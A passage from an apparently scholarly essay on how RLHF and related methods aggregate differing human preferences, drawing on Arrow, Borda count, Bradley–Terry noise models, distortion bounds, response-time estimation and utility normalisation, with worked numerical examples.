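A developer can avoid the problem by using a rule that is less sensitive to the opponents. A *maximal lottery* is a probability mix of answers that no other mix beats in expected majority margin. In the example it always gives A, with or without B2, because majorities prefer A to both other answers. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which adding a third option changed the result of RLHF but not that of the maximal lottery. Gölz and colleagues prove that the maximal lottery's worst-case performance doesn't depend on how the developer samples pairs. But the rule produces a choice, not a ranking, so a developer who needs a ranking still has to specify which opponents count.

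The best option in that case is to fix the comparison set, and how often each answer is drawn from it, before collecting any labels, and to publish both. A higher score then means that people more often prefer the answer to one drawn at random from that set. New candidates don't change the order of existing ones, because they aren't automatically added to the set. Arrow's independence still fails, since the order of two answers may change when people change how they rank other answers in the set. Maskin's argument that such rankings are evidence of strength of preference partly defends that dependence.

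That defence doesn't apply if the ranking depends on how often a model repeats itself, when a developer stops training, or how many versions a company enters, because none of these is evidence about what people want.

Collecting labels on the current model's answers helps developers catch mistakes in the reward that the model has begun to exploit. They can still keep a fixed comparison distribution by reweighting the labels, as Arena does, but this becomes unreliable for rare answers. If an answer should make up a fifth of the opponents but the model gives it only once in a thousand times, each appearance has to count 200 times, so developers would also need to keep sampling some answers from the published set.

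A published distribution can still be the wrong one, and publishing it doesn't add information that pairwise comparisons lack. Haghtalab and colleagues describe two populations that no choice of weights can distinguish, because they produce identical comparisons among six models. In one, everybody's favourite is among the top three. In the other, 40% of people rank those three models last.

A developer can at least check which rankings depend on the weights given to the opponents. If one answer does at least as well as another against every opponent, it ranks at least as high whatever the weights. A does better than B against two of the three opponents but worse against B2, so their ranking depends on the weights. A developer who gives B2 a weight of 15% and one who gives it 25% will train their models towards different answers, and both need to explain their choice.

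## Whether noisy choices reveal strength of preference

Harsanyi's and Sen's alternatives to Arrow require information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another, which a single label doesn't record. One way to estimate this is from how consistently people choose. Someone who much prefers A to B will pick A nearly every time, while someone who barely prefers it will often pick B. The reward model in RLHF relies on this idea. Its scores can measure how much one person values each answer, but they usually don't measure this for a group of people with different values.

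### From one person's choices to numbers

The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced the idea in 1927. In his model, each option has a fixed value to a person, random noise changes how good it seems at the moment of choice, and the person picks whichever option seems better. This is a *random-utility model*. Thurstone's noise follows a bell curve, while the Bradley–Terry model of 1952 corresponds to a slightly different distribution. Luce later derived the Bradley–Terry formula from conditions on a single person's choices, and the economist Daniel McFadden made it a standard tool for studying consumers.

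Let u(a) and u(b) be the values of two answers to one person, and let p be the probability that they pick a. Let s be their *steadiness*, meaning how sharply their choices respond to a difference in value. With steadiness included, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s[u(a)-u(b)]}}.$$

Dividing p by 1 − p gives the odds of picking a, which equal $e^{s[u(a)-u(b)]}$. Taking logarithms turns the odds into a difference in value:

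$$u(a)-u(b) = \frac{1}{s}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With s at 1, someone who picks a over b 73% of the time values a 1 unit more than b, and someone who picks a 95% of the time values it 3 units more. The formula also makes a testable prediction. If a person picks a over b 75% of the time and b over c 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. The odds multiply to 9 to 1, so the person should pick a over c 90% of the time.

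The rest of the formula depends on assumptions about noise, including its distribution. Under Bradley–Terry, a preference that someone expresses 99% of the time is 4.2 times as strong as one they express 75% of the time. Under Thurstone's bell curve, it is 3.4 times as strong. Choices among several answers could show which distribution fits better, but developers usually assume one.

Another assumption is that choices are equally noisy for every pair of answers. A labeller might pick a correct proof over a subtly wrong one only 60% of the time because the mistake is hard to find. The formula treats this as near-indifference, although the labeller may care strongly about getting a correct proof.

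The formula also needs a value for s, which one person's choices can't supply because s only appears multiplied by the difference in value. This hardly matters for one person, since s just sets the unit of the scale, but it can decide the result when two people's values are added. Suppose Ann picks A over B 95% of the time, and Ben picks B over A 73% of the time. If both have a steadiness of 1, Ann gains 3 from A and Ben loses 1, so A has the higher total. But if Ann's steadiness is 4 and Ben's is still 1, she gains only 0.75 and B has the higher total. A developer who assumes equal steadiness therefore counts steadier choosers as caring more.

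### Why a crowd is different

Developers seldom ask anyone the same question twice. They collect labels from many people and pool them, so a win rate of 60% describes the crowd and not any one person. At least three very different populations would pick A over B 60% of the time, even if everyone has a steadiness of 1:

| Population | Average gain from A over B |
|---|---|
| Everyone gains 0.405 | +0.41 |
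| Half gain 10 and half lose 1.386 | +4.31 |
| Three-quarters gain 1.386 and a quarter lose 10 | −1.46 |

A developer who wants the highest average utility should choose A for the first two populations and B for the third. The pooled labels are the same for all three, so the reward model scores A 0.405 higher than B each time.

The difference barely shows in the labels because the chance of picking A levels off as it nears 100%. If someone's gain from A rises from 1 to 2, their chance of picking it rises by 15 percentage points, but if the gain rises from 5 to 6, the chance rises by only 0.4 points. In the third population, the people who lose 10 pick B almost every time, but they would do so nearly as often if they lost only 5.

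Procaccia and colleagues prove that with just two people and two answers, any method can miss the average by an arbitrarily large amount, even with unlimited labels. In the second population, for example, if the half who gain 10 gained 100 instead, the average would rise to about 49 while the win rate stayed almost exactly the same. The majority still favours the answer with the higher average when the two groups are equally large, but it may not when they are unequal, as in the third population.

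*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) points out that the pooled choices also stop following the Bradley–Terry model, even if each person follows it perfectly. Suppose half of people value a, b and c at 8, 4 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. The crowd picks a over b 74% of the time, and b over c 74% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, these odds multiply, so the crowd should pick a over c 89% of the time, but it does so only 75% of the time. A developer can use this test to detect that the model is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the average.

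### What a reward model averages instead

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises college applicants. Low-income students benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for them, while high-income students slightly prefer to read about something else. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 each when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 10 each. Mentioning it produces an average gain of 1.2 per user. But most labels favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to leave it out.

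Since the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count, Siththaranjan and colleagues can say exactly what it averages. Assuming that each person always picks the answer they prefer,

$$\text{Borda score of } a = \text{average over people } i \text{ of } F_i\big(u_i(a)\big),$$

where $F_i(x)$ is the share of all answers that person i values at x or less. Borda count thus replaces each person's values with percentiles. A high-income student may be almost indifferent between 100 answers, but if they like the one about the grant least, it is at their 1st percentile. For a low-income student who likes it best, it is at the 100th. Its average is about 21, well below the 50 of an answer that everyone places in the middle.

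Percentiles overstate how much the difference between answers matters to people who hardly care and understate how much it matters to people who care a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat this as only partly a fault, since a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a similar effect as a weight on each person. It assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the feature differences between compared answers follow a bell curve. RLHF then multiplies each person's utility by their average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is the probability that they pick one answer over the other, and averages the results across people. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the person is equally likely to pick either answer, and about 0.01 when they pick the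 same one 99% of the time.

As a person's preferences get stronger, their weight in RLHF falls in inverse proportion, so the weight multiplied by the strength levels off instead of falling to zero. Beyond some point, caring more neither increases nor reduces their influence. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that RLHF ignores the people who care most.

### When the order still comes out right

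A developer who only needs to rank answers by average utility can sometimes do so. Siththaranjan and colleagues give one sufficient condition, which concerns how far each person's utility for an answer deviates from the population's average. If these deviations are independent across answers and all follow the same distribution, and if small ones are possible, the learned reward ranks the answers correctly. This is because the chance that a random person prefers one answer to another then depends only on the gap between the answers' average utilities, and grows with it.

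Careless labelling might produce deviations like these, but differences in values usually won't, because some answers divide people more than others and someone who likes one blunt answer will probably like the next. In the Pell Grant example, the deviations for the answer about the grant are large and lopsided.

Borda count can fail to rank answers by their average value even when a majority prefers the answer with the higher average in every pair. Suppose each of Condorcet's 81 voters values their middle candidate halfway between the other two, and the 41 who prefer Peter to Paul care twice as much as the other 40. Peter then has the highest average, followed by Paul and then Jack. Majorities support the same order, but Borda count puts Paul first.

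Aouad and colleagues propose a different condition, *symmetry*, which requires every pattern of deviations from the average to be exactly as common as its mirror image. The condition allows some answers to be more divisive than others. If two answers have the same average, anyone who favours the first by some amount has a counterpart who favours the second by the same amount, so the votes split evenly. Raising the first answer's average makes everyone more likely to pick it. The majority therefore always prefers the answer with the higher average, so majority cycles are impossible.

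RLHF can still get the order wrong under symmetry, because it ranks answers by Borda count. Aouad and colleagues instead choose the reward that contradicts the fewest labels, which amounts to Kemeny's rule. They tested this on simulated users modelled on real people, without requiring symmetry. Standard RLHF disagreed with the population's true average preference on 12% of comparisons, while their method disagreed on 8%.

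Symmetry holds in the table's second population, where the two groups are equally large, but fails in the third and in the Pell Grant example. In both cases where it fails, a minority has much more at stake than the majority, which is when a developer would most want to know how strongly people feel.

Without some such condition, no method works. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons from anonymous people don't generally reveal how answers rank by average utility. Their proof assumes that people always pick the answer they prefer. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to people whose choices are noisy, under any model in which the chance of picking an answer varies continuously with its value.

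A developer can at least look for signs of hidden disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each answer a spread of values instead of a single score. In their dataset, half the labels recorded which answer was more helpful and half which was less harmful. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness labels alone, 77% for the harmlessness labels alone and 53% for the two combined. A low figure is a reason not to read the scores as average utilities, though it doesn't supply the correct averages.

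### The worst case

Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average utility a developer can lose. In their model, everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and everyone has the same steadiness s, which they call β. Each person compares one pair. *Distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by what a method achieves, in the worst case. Even with unlimited labels and a large number of answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

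$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}.$$

This is about 2.5 when s is 5. At that steadiness, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

The proof uses a population in which every comparison is a tie. With s at 5, suppose 2.47% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The first group almost always picks the special answer, and the second picks it just under half the time, so overall it wins exactly half its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another, so no method can identify the special answer from the comparisons. Yet its average utility is 0.0247, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others.

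The figure of 2.5 comes from the shape of the curve that links values to choices. A gain of 1 moves a person's chance of picking an answer from 50% to 99.3%, or 49 points. A gain of 0.01 moves it by only 1.25 points, but a hundred people with that gain move the total by 125 points, 2.5 times as much.

The problem gets worse when people choose more consistently. The bound rises from 1.08 when s is 1 to about 5 when s is 10. If people always picked the answer they preferred, their choices would reveal only how they rank the answers. Noise in their choices reveals how strong their preferences are, although a developer needs more labels to measure this when people choose less consistently.

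Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where the utility scale has its zero, and choices don't reveal that. If we add 0.5 to every utility in the example, nobody's choices change, but the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.03. The result that no method can find the special answer is therefore more secure than the figure for the resulting loss of utility.

Nash learning, which trains a model to win at least half its comparisons with any other model, achieves the lowest possible distortion. When s is 5, its worst-case distortion is 2.5, even if the model must stay close to its starting point. RLHF's worst case is higher, though no more than 6.4 if there is no limit on how far the model can move. If the model must stay close to its starting point, RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially with s.

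To see why, suppose s is 5 and people value three answers as follows:

| | 97% of people | 3% of people | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.030 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.970 |

People pick A over B 71% of the time. But B beats C 3.6% of the time and A beats C only 3.2% of the time, because the few people who love B nearly always pick it. If 99% of the sampled answers are C, this small difference outweighs the direct comparison between A and B, and B gets a higher reward than A. C gets the highest reward, but if the starting model almost never gives C, the limit on how far training can move the model keeps C rare. Training then mostly shifts the model from A to B, although A is worth more than six times as much on average.

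Nash learning avoids this problem because it uses the win rate for each pair and ignores how often the pair was compared. For the same reason, it avoids the unlimited distortion that RLHF can have when the draws are correlated. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the starting model, which is closer to ordinary practice.

A guarantee about the population's average also doesn't protect any particular group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) considers whether a developer can give several overlapping groups the same guarantee at once by serving users differently based on their account information.

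### Linking two labels to the same person

Knowing which labels came from the same person helps a lot, even if the labels stay pseudonymous. Suppose everyone in the three populations that pick A 60% of the time compares A with B twice, choosing afresh each time. The share who pick A both times is 36% in the first population, 52% in the second and 48% in the third, so the second label shows how much people differ from one another.

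Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of labels to correct *direct preference optimisation*, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and, like RLHF, tends to favour mediocre answers. In one of their examples, a third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value them at 0, 1 and 4, and the rest value only the medium one, at 1. The medium summary has the highest Borda score, although its average value is 1 and the other two average 1.33. The correction estimates how much people disagree about each pair and adjusts the predicted win rate accordingly. It is an approximation, but in a small simulation it brought the trained model closer to the best one.

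With more information, the average can be recovered exactly. Suppose a developer knows what types of user there are, all equally common, and gets a label from each type on every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model with s at 1,

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{every type picks } a)}{\Pr(\text{every type picks } b)} = e^{\text{sum of all types' gains from } a \text{ over } b}.$$

This holds because the odds for the separate types multiply. A developer can therefore train on the unanimous labels alone. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss function that trains the language model directly and reliably finds the best model must discard every pair on which the types disagree. If ten types each choose at even odds, they all agree on only 0.2% of pairs.

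In an experiment with a language model and three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively, the reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results wastes fewer labels but takes more computation and storage.

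### Asking again, or timing the answer

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, drop the requirement to know people's types. They study what a developer can learn by asking each person to compare the same pair several times. One of their methods builds on the identity

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

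Here $p^k$ is the chance that the person picks a in each of the first k comparisons. In the simplest form of the method, each person keeps choosing until they switch. Someone who picks a three times and then b scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. Someone who starts with b is scored the same way, but with a minus sign. Averaging these scores over many people and dividing by s gives the average gain from a over b.

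Some people would take a very long time to switch, so Aiyer and Shao set a maximum number of comparisons per person. They often stop at random before reaching it and give later comparisons extra weight to compensate. They prove that the maximum needs to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that the developer wants to detect. No method can do better. In one set of simulations, their method used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person on average.

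Even that may be hard to collect. Aiyer and Shao note that in January 2024 Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each, and the method needs repeated votes on the same pair and task. It also assumes that each repetition is an independent choice. People remember what they picked a minute ago and may repeat it to be consistent, which would make a mild preference look strong.

If we record response times, we don't need to ask twice. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. The evidence builds up faster when the options differ more in value. If we ignore the times, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

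Response times can separate people whose choices look the same. With the threshold at 1, people who gain 5 and people who gain 10 both pick A practically every time, but the second group takes half as long on average. Echenique and colleagues prove that one timed choice from each of many anonymous people is enough to estimate the average gain if everyone has the same threshold, which the developer doesn't need to know in advance.

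The shared threshold is a strong assumption. A cautious person with a threshold of 2 who gains 10 takes as long to choose, on average, as someone with a threshold of 1 who gains 5. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes the threshold as depending on the task and the individual. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that one timed choice per person can't reveal thresholds that vary freely, and that their estimate then approaches the lowest threshold in the population. They suggest estimating a separate threshold for each known group of people or type of task.

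Their evidence from real people is encouraging but limited. It comes from 98 participants who chose between a small reward today and a larger one later. On a scale where 1 means that the estimated preferences point in exactly the right direction, the method scored about 0.998, compared with 0.994 for choices alone. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites other studies in which response times often tracked differences in utility. But people choosing between a chatbot's answers also have to read them, so a choice may be slow only because an answer is long. Echenique and colleagues can subtract a delay that is the same for everyone, but reading time varies with the answer and the reader.

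### The exchange rate between people

With enough choices from each person, a developer can measure how strong each of that person's preferences is relative to the others. Adding up different people's preferences also requires converting their scales to a common one. All these methods do this by assuming that people are equally steady or equally cautious, so that a given gain affects everyone's choices in the same way. This statistical assumption amounts to the comparison between people that Arrow thought had no meaning.

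The assumption also affects ordinary RLHF, which doesn't set out to measure average utility. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three answers. Halving everybody's steadiness reverses the order of the top two answers in the learned reward, although nobody's valuation of any answer changes.

How consistently people answer probably varies with their expertise, fatigue, pay and how seriously they take the task. Experts may recognise a good medical answer every time, while other people hesitate. A developer may be happy to give experts more influence on factual questions. Giving more influence on moral questions to people who answer consistently is much harder to defend, since they may just be more practised at filling in surveys.

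Sen's partial comparability still helps when steadiness is only roughly known. If Ann and Ben are equally steady, Ann gains three times as much from A as Ben loses. If neither is more than twice as steady as the other, she gains at least 1.5 times as much as he loses, so A still has the higher total. If one of them could be four times as steady, her gain could be as little as 0.75 times his loss, and their choices alone don't show which answer has the higher total.

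## Whether people's stated intensities can be put on one scale

Choices alone don't show how strong Ann's preferences are compared with Ben's. A developer could instead ask people how much better one answer is than another. Most people can reply, and their replies contain information that a choice lacks. But adding the replies together still requires a common unit, and the choice of unit can change which answer scores highest, as the earlier example of doubling Ben's ratings showed.

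### Asking what an improvement is worth

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that developers collect the wrong kind of data. If one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another polishes the style of a different answer, the labels record one win for each. A developer choosing between the models can't tell from the labels which improvement matters more.

No method that uses only which answer is preferred on each prompt can always select the best available model. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two people who agree on which answers are better will still prefer different models if each cares more about a different prompt. They would give the same labels, so any such method must select the same model for both and be wrong for one of them, however many labels of this kind it has.

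One proposed remedy is to ask labellers for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The developer then fits rewards so that the gap between two answers matches the stated amount. With enough data, this method finds the best model, provided that each extra dollar is worth as much to a labeller as the last.

Whitfill and Slocum collected amounts from five labellers for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. The labellers reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing. Rewards fitted to the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 55.92% less squared error than rewards fitted to the choices alone. That comparison favours the new method, which trains on the quantity being predicted, but it still shows that the amounts are not just noise and that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't recover them from choices.

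They then trained a small language model in both ways, using direct preference optimisation for the choices and an adapted version of it for the amounts. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether the answers in each pair differed mainly in substance or in style.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
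| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on amounts hardly changed how often the model favoured the preferred answer, but more of its successes were on pairs that labellers cared about more. In a simpler experiment, labellers also said which of two whole models they preferred, where the two differed on only three prompts. Training on amounts picked a model the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices.

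### Whose preference the amounts measure

Whitfill and Slocum explain in a footnote that they want to satisfy the developer's own preference, so they don't face the social choice problem of combining different people's preferences. Their theorem would apply equally to a developer who labelled everything alone. It shows that even one person has to say how strong their preferences are before a method can trade one prompt off against another.

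Pooling the five labellers' data raises the problem of a common unit again. The researchers divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying a utility function by a positive constant leaves the preference unchanged. But the theorem covers multiplying every value by the same constant. Using a different divisor for each labeller changes how an improvement judged by one labeller compares with an improvement judged by another.

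Suppose two labellers would name the same amount for any given improvement. One sees three serious errors and names $10, $20 and $30, while the other sees three typing mistakes and names $1, $2 and $3. After the division, the worst typing mistake counts as much as the worst error. If each labeller judged thousands of randomly assigned pairs, the errors they saw would be about equally serious and this distortion would mostly disappear. The division would still remove any real difference in how much the labellers care about good answers.

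Dividing each labeller's answers by their standard deviation may be fine for Whitfill and Slocum's purpose. If labellers are instruments for measuring the developer's preference, the division is calibration, like converting readings from Fahrenheit to Celsius. It also let Whitfill and Slocum combine amounts of money with answers from a variant in which labellers rated each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. But if the labellers stand for people whose own interests count, the divisor determines how much weight each person gets.

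### Money as the unit

Money looks like a common unit. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives the example of two people who want the same item, which one values at $100 and the other at $50. Giving it to the first person seems reasonable. But a rule that ignores the units of people's valuations can't do so on the ground that the first person values it more, because it must treat this case the same as one in which both value the item at $50.

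Measuring intensity by willingness to pay favors people with more money. Suppose a given gain in well-being is worth the same fraction of anybody's income. A user who earns $200,000 and would pay $10 for answer A then outbids nine users who earn $20,000 and would each pay $1 for answer B, although all ten care equally. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes a proposal by Fleurbaey and Zuber that would reduce this bias. They rescale people's utilities so that a little extra money would be worth the same to everyone if they were at a poverty line. The developer would then need to know how each person's valuation of money changes with income, which is much harder to ask about than a price.

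The ranking of options by total gains can also depend on whether gains are measured in money or in another good. Peitler and Schlag (2024) prove this in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* with an example, adapted here to computing time. A developer can give Ann one hour of computing or give Ben $2. Ann values an hour at $3, and Ben values a dollar as much as two hours. Measured in dollars, Ann's gain is 3 and Ben's is 2. Measured in hours, Ann's gain is 1 and Ben's is 4. The unit therefore determines which option has the larger total, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

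### Giving everyone the same range

A developer who doesn't want wealth to matter could give everyone a scale of the same length. Each person's worst alternative gets 0, their best gets 1, and the rest fall in between according to the gambles the person would accept. Adding up these numbers is called *relative utilitarianism*. Arrow credited the 0–1 scale to Abraham Kaplan, according to *Fair Utilitarianism*.

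The earlier example with two people's costs showed that stretching everyone's values to the same range violates independence. Even adding an alternative that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose Ann values answer A at 10 and answer B at 0, while Ben and Cara each value A at 0 and B at 4. A third answer, D, is worth 5 to Ann and −6 to each of the others. Everybody prefers A to D, so there is no reason to give D. This table shows the rescaled values with and without D.

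| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A and B only* | | | | |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *With D* | | | | |
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

B wins when the developer considers only A and B, but adding D to the list makes A win. Ben and Cara dislike D so much that including it shrinks the gap between A and B from 1 to 0.4 on each of their scales. Arrow had already noticed that adding or removing such inferior alternatives changes the 0–1 scale.

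Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, defend this dependence on other alternatives. They argue that if comparisons between people have to rest on those people's preferences, Arrow's independence condition must fail. Nobody can tell how strongly Ben prefers B to A from that preference alone, so the evidence has to come from how he ranks A and B against other alternatives, including gambles. They weaken Arrow's conditions, mainly by letting the collective ranking respond to strength of preference, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets the resulting conditions.

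Peitler and Schlag illustrate the point with an example from David Pearce. Four children would each get 1,001 toys under option x and 1,000 under option y. A fifth child dies under x and survives under y. If we rescale each child's preferences from 0 to 1 using only x and y, the extra toy counts as one full unit for each of the four, and x wins by 4 to 1. If we also include, for each of the four, a possible outcome in which that child dies, losing one toy barely lowers that child's score, and y wins. The added outcomes aren't available options, but they show how little is at stake for the four.

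A developer therefore has to decide which alternatives set the ends of the scale. Peitler and Schlag compare two policies. One uses only the alternatives currently on offer, so removing D can reverse the order of A and B, as in the table. The other uses every alternative that could arise in the setting, so removing D from the menu doesn't change the order of A and B, but that order still depends on what people think of D. Under both policies, an extra alternative has an effect only if someone rates it above their existing best or below their existing worst.

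A language model's possible answers include some that could get a person killed. If those answers set the bottom of the scale, the difference between a clear answer and a muddled one shrinks to almost nothing, by an amount that depends on how much each person dreads the worst case. Leaving such answers out avoids this, but the developer must then specify which answers the scale covers.

The 0–1 scale also faces a moral objection. If Ann cares mildly about everything a model might say and Ben cares intensely, the scale gives them the same maximum influence. Karni and Weymark (2024) accept this in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. They say that the scale treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being, even if they don't, and like Robbins, they present this as an ethical judgment. They start from Harsanyi's premises, which don't determine how much weight each person gets.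 They then add the requirement that two alternatives must tie if two people have opposite preferences between them, of equal strength on the 0–1 scale, and everyone else is indifferent, which makes all the weights equal.

### Equal range or equal variance

Sen doubted that the 0–1 scale is especially fair, because other scales treat people just as symmetrically. For instance, one could set each person's worst alternative at 0 and make their values for all the alternatives add up to 1. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord try to choose among such scales by asking which one gives everybody an equal say. They mostly discuss a person who is uncertain between moral theories, but the mathematics is the same for a group of people.

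They object that equal range takes only each person's highest and lowest values into account. Suppose Ann finds five of ten answers acceptable and values each at 1, and finds the other five unacceptable and values each at 0. Ben loves one answer and hates another, and values four of the others at 0.55 and four at 0.45. Whenever Ann isn't indifferent between two of those eight answers, she outweighs Ben by at least ten to one. Ben has little influence except in comparisons that involve the answer he loves or the one he hates.

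Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors tentatively prefer to equalise the variance of people's values by dividing each person's values by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum do. In this example, that would multiply Ben's differences by about 2.2 relative to Ann's. He would have more influence over ordinary answers, but still much less than Ann.

Equal variance doesn't restore independence. With only A and B in the earlier table, Ben and Cara's combined preference for B outweighs Ann's preference for A by 4 to 2. Adding D reverses this, and Ann's preference outweighs theirs by about 2.4 to 1.9. This is expected because, as *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post, notes, no such method can satisfy independence if it respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator.

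Rescaling separately for every decision also turns both equal range and equal variance into majority voting when there are only two answers, because everyone who has a preference gets the same influence. Applied pair by pair to the 23 people from the earlier example, either method would reproduce the majority cycle. Either method would also give someone as much influence on a trivial decision as on one that could ruin their life.

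Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors set each person's scale once, based on variance across all possible decisions. Someone who cares mainly about medical questions can then have more influence on those and less on everything else. But the variance depends on how often each alternative comes up, so the developer needs a probability for every prompt and set of answers. If half the prompts are about medicine, that person's scale shrinks, which reduces their influence on medical answers. A developer who builds the dataset for other reasons would set people's influence unintentionally.

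### Fixed rating scales

Ratings from 1 to 5 seem to avoid rescaling. If a 4 always means the same thing, adding D to the list doesn't change the ratings of A and B, so independence, restated for ratings, would hold.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* that people use rating scales differently, so an average rating mixes differences in quality with differences in how people use the scale. They had 15 experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. On an index of agreement where 1 means identical rankings, the experts scored 0.795 when they compared paintings in pairs and 0.697 when they rated them. The index depends only on the order of the paintings, so it isn't lowered when one expert simply rates more generously than another.

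In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants also agreed more when they compared captions than when they rated them directly. But in *JudgmentBench* (2026), an annotator's choice between two outputs matched the majority of the other annotators only 66.2% of the time.

Individual raters can be consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators to rate the similarity of texts on a five-point scale and later repeated some of the questions. For each of three questions, annotators gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats and never moved by more than one point. Two different annotators were more than one point apart in about 16% to 22% of comparisons. The sample is small, but the results suggest that much of the variation between raters comes from lasting differences rather than carelessness, so asking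 each person again would not remove it. We can't tell from the ratings how much of the difference is opinion and how much is habit in using the scale.

Zhao and colleagues use comparisons to order the paintings and ratings to fix the scale. They choose paintings on which the experts' ratings nearly agree as anchors for the rest. Shared anchors are a sensible way to measure quality, but they are less useful for measuring how much people have at stake, because two people can agree that an answer deserves a 2 when it would harm only one of them.

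### Exaggeration

When strength of preference affects the result, people gain by overstating it. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) cites as an advantage of normalised scales that nobody can outweigh everyone else by reporting enormous numbers. But people can still exaggerate within the scale. In the example with D, A wins by 2.2 to 2.0. If Ben pretends that A is as bad for him as D, his value for A falls from 0.6 to 0, A's total drops to 1.6, and B wins.

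Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings from 0 to 10. Three evaluators think an answer deserves 3, 6 and 6, so the average is 5. If the first evaluator reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 this evaluator wanted. The median, or middle rating, is 6 in both cases. An evaluator whose only aim is to bring the median closer to their own rating can never gain by misreporting.

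That condition is unlikely to hold when the ratings decide which of two answers a model gives. Suppose three people rate A and B honestly:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

A has the higher median, but Ann prefers B. If she reports 0 for A, its median falls to 3 and B wins. This moves A's median further from her honest rating of 6, but she doesn't mind because she cares about which answer wins.

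The median also discards most of the information the developer wanted from the ratings. It resists exaggeration in the 3, 6, 6 example because it ignores how far the low rating lies below the middle one. An evaluator who honestly rates the answer 0, perhaps because it would do them serious harm, has no more effect than one who finds it slightly disappointing.

The incentive to exaggerate depends on who is replying. Whitfill and Slocum paid their labellers about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with one another, so the labellers had little to gain from exaggerating, though the bonuses may have encouraged them to guess what others would say. Members of the public who know that their replies will shape a widely used model have a stronger motive to overstate their views. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying a system in which each person divides a fixed budget among all the prompts. Rich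 and poor people would have the same budget, and exaggerating on one prompt would leave less for the others. People could still gain by putting most of their budget where they expected a close result, even if they cared more about something else.

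## Whether the collective preference must be a consistent ranking

Pairwise majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement that the collective preference be an ordering, meaning a complete and transitive ranking. A developer who could do without an ordering would therefore escape his theorem. Standard RLHF always produces an ordering, but users see only the model's answers. If the model only has to answer users, the developer needs a way to choose its answers, which may not require an ordering.

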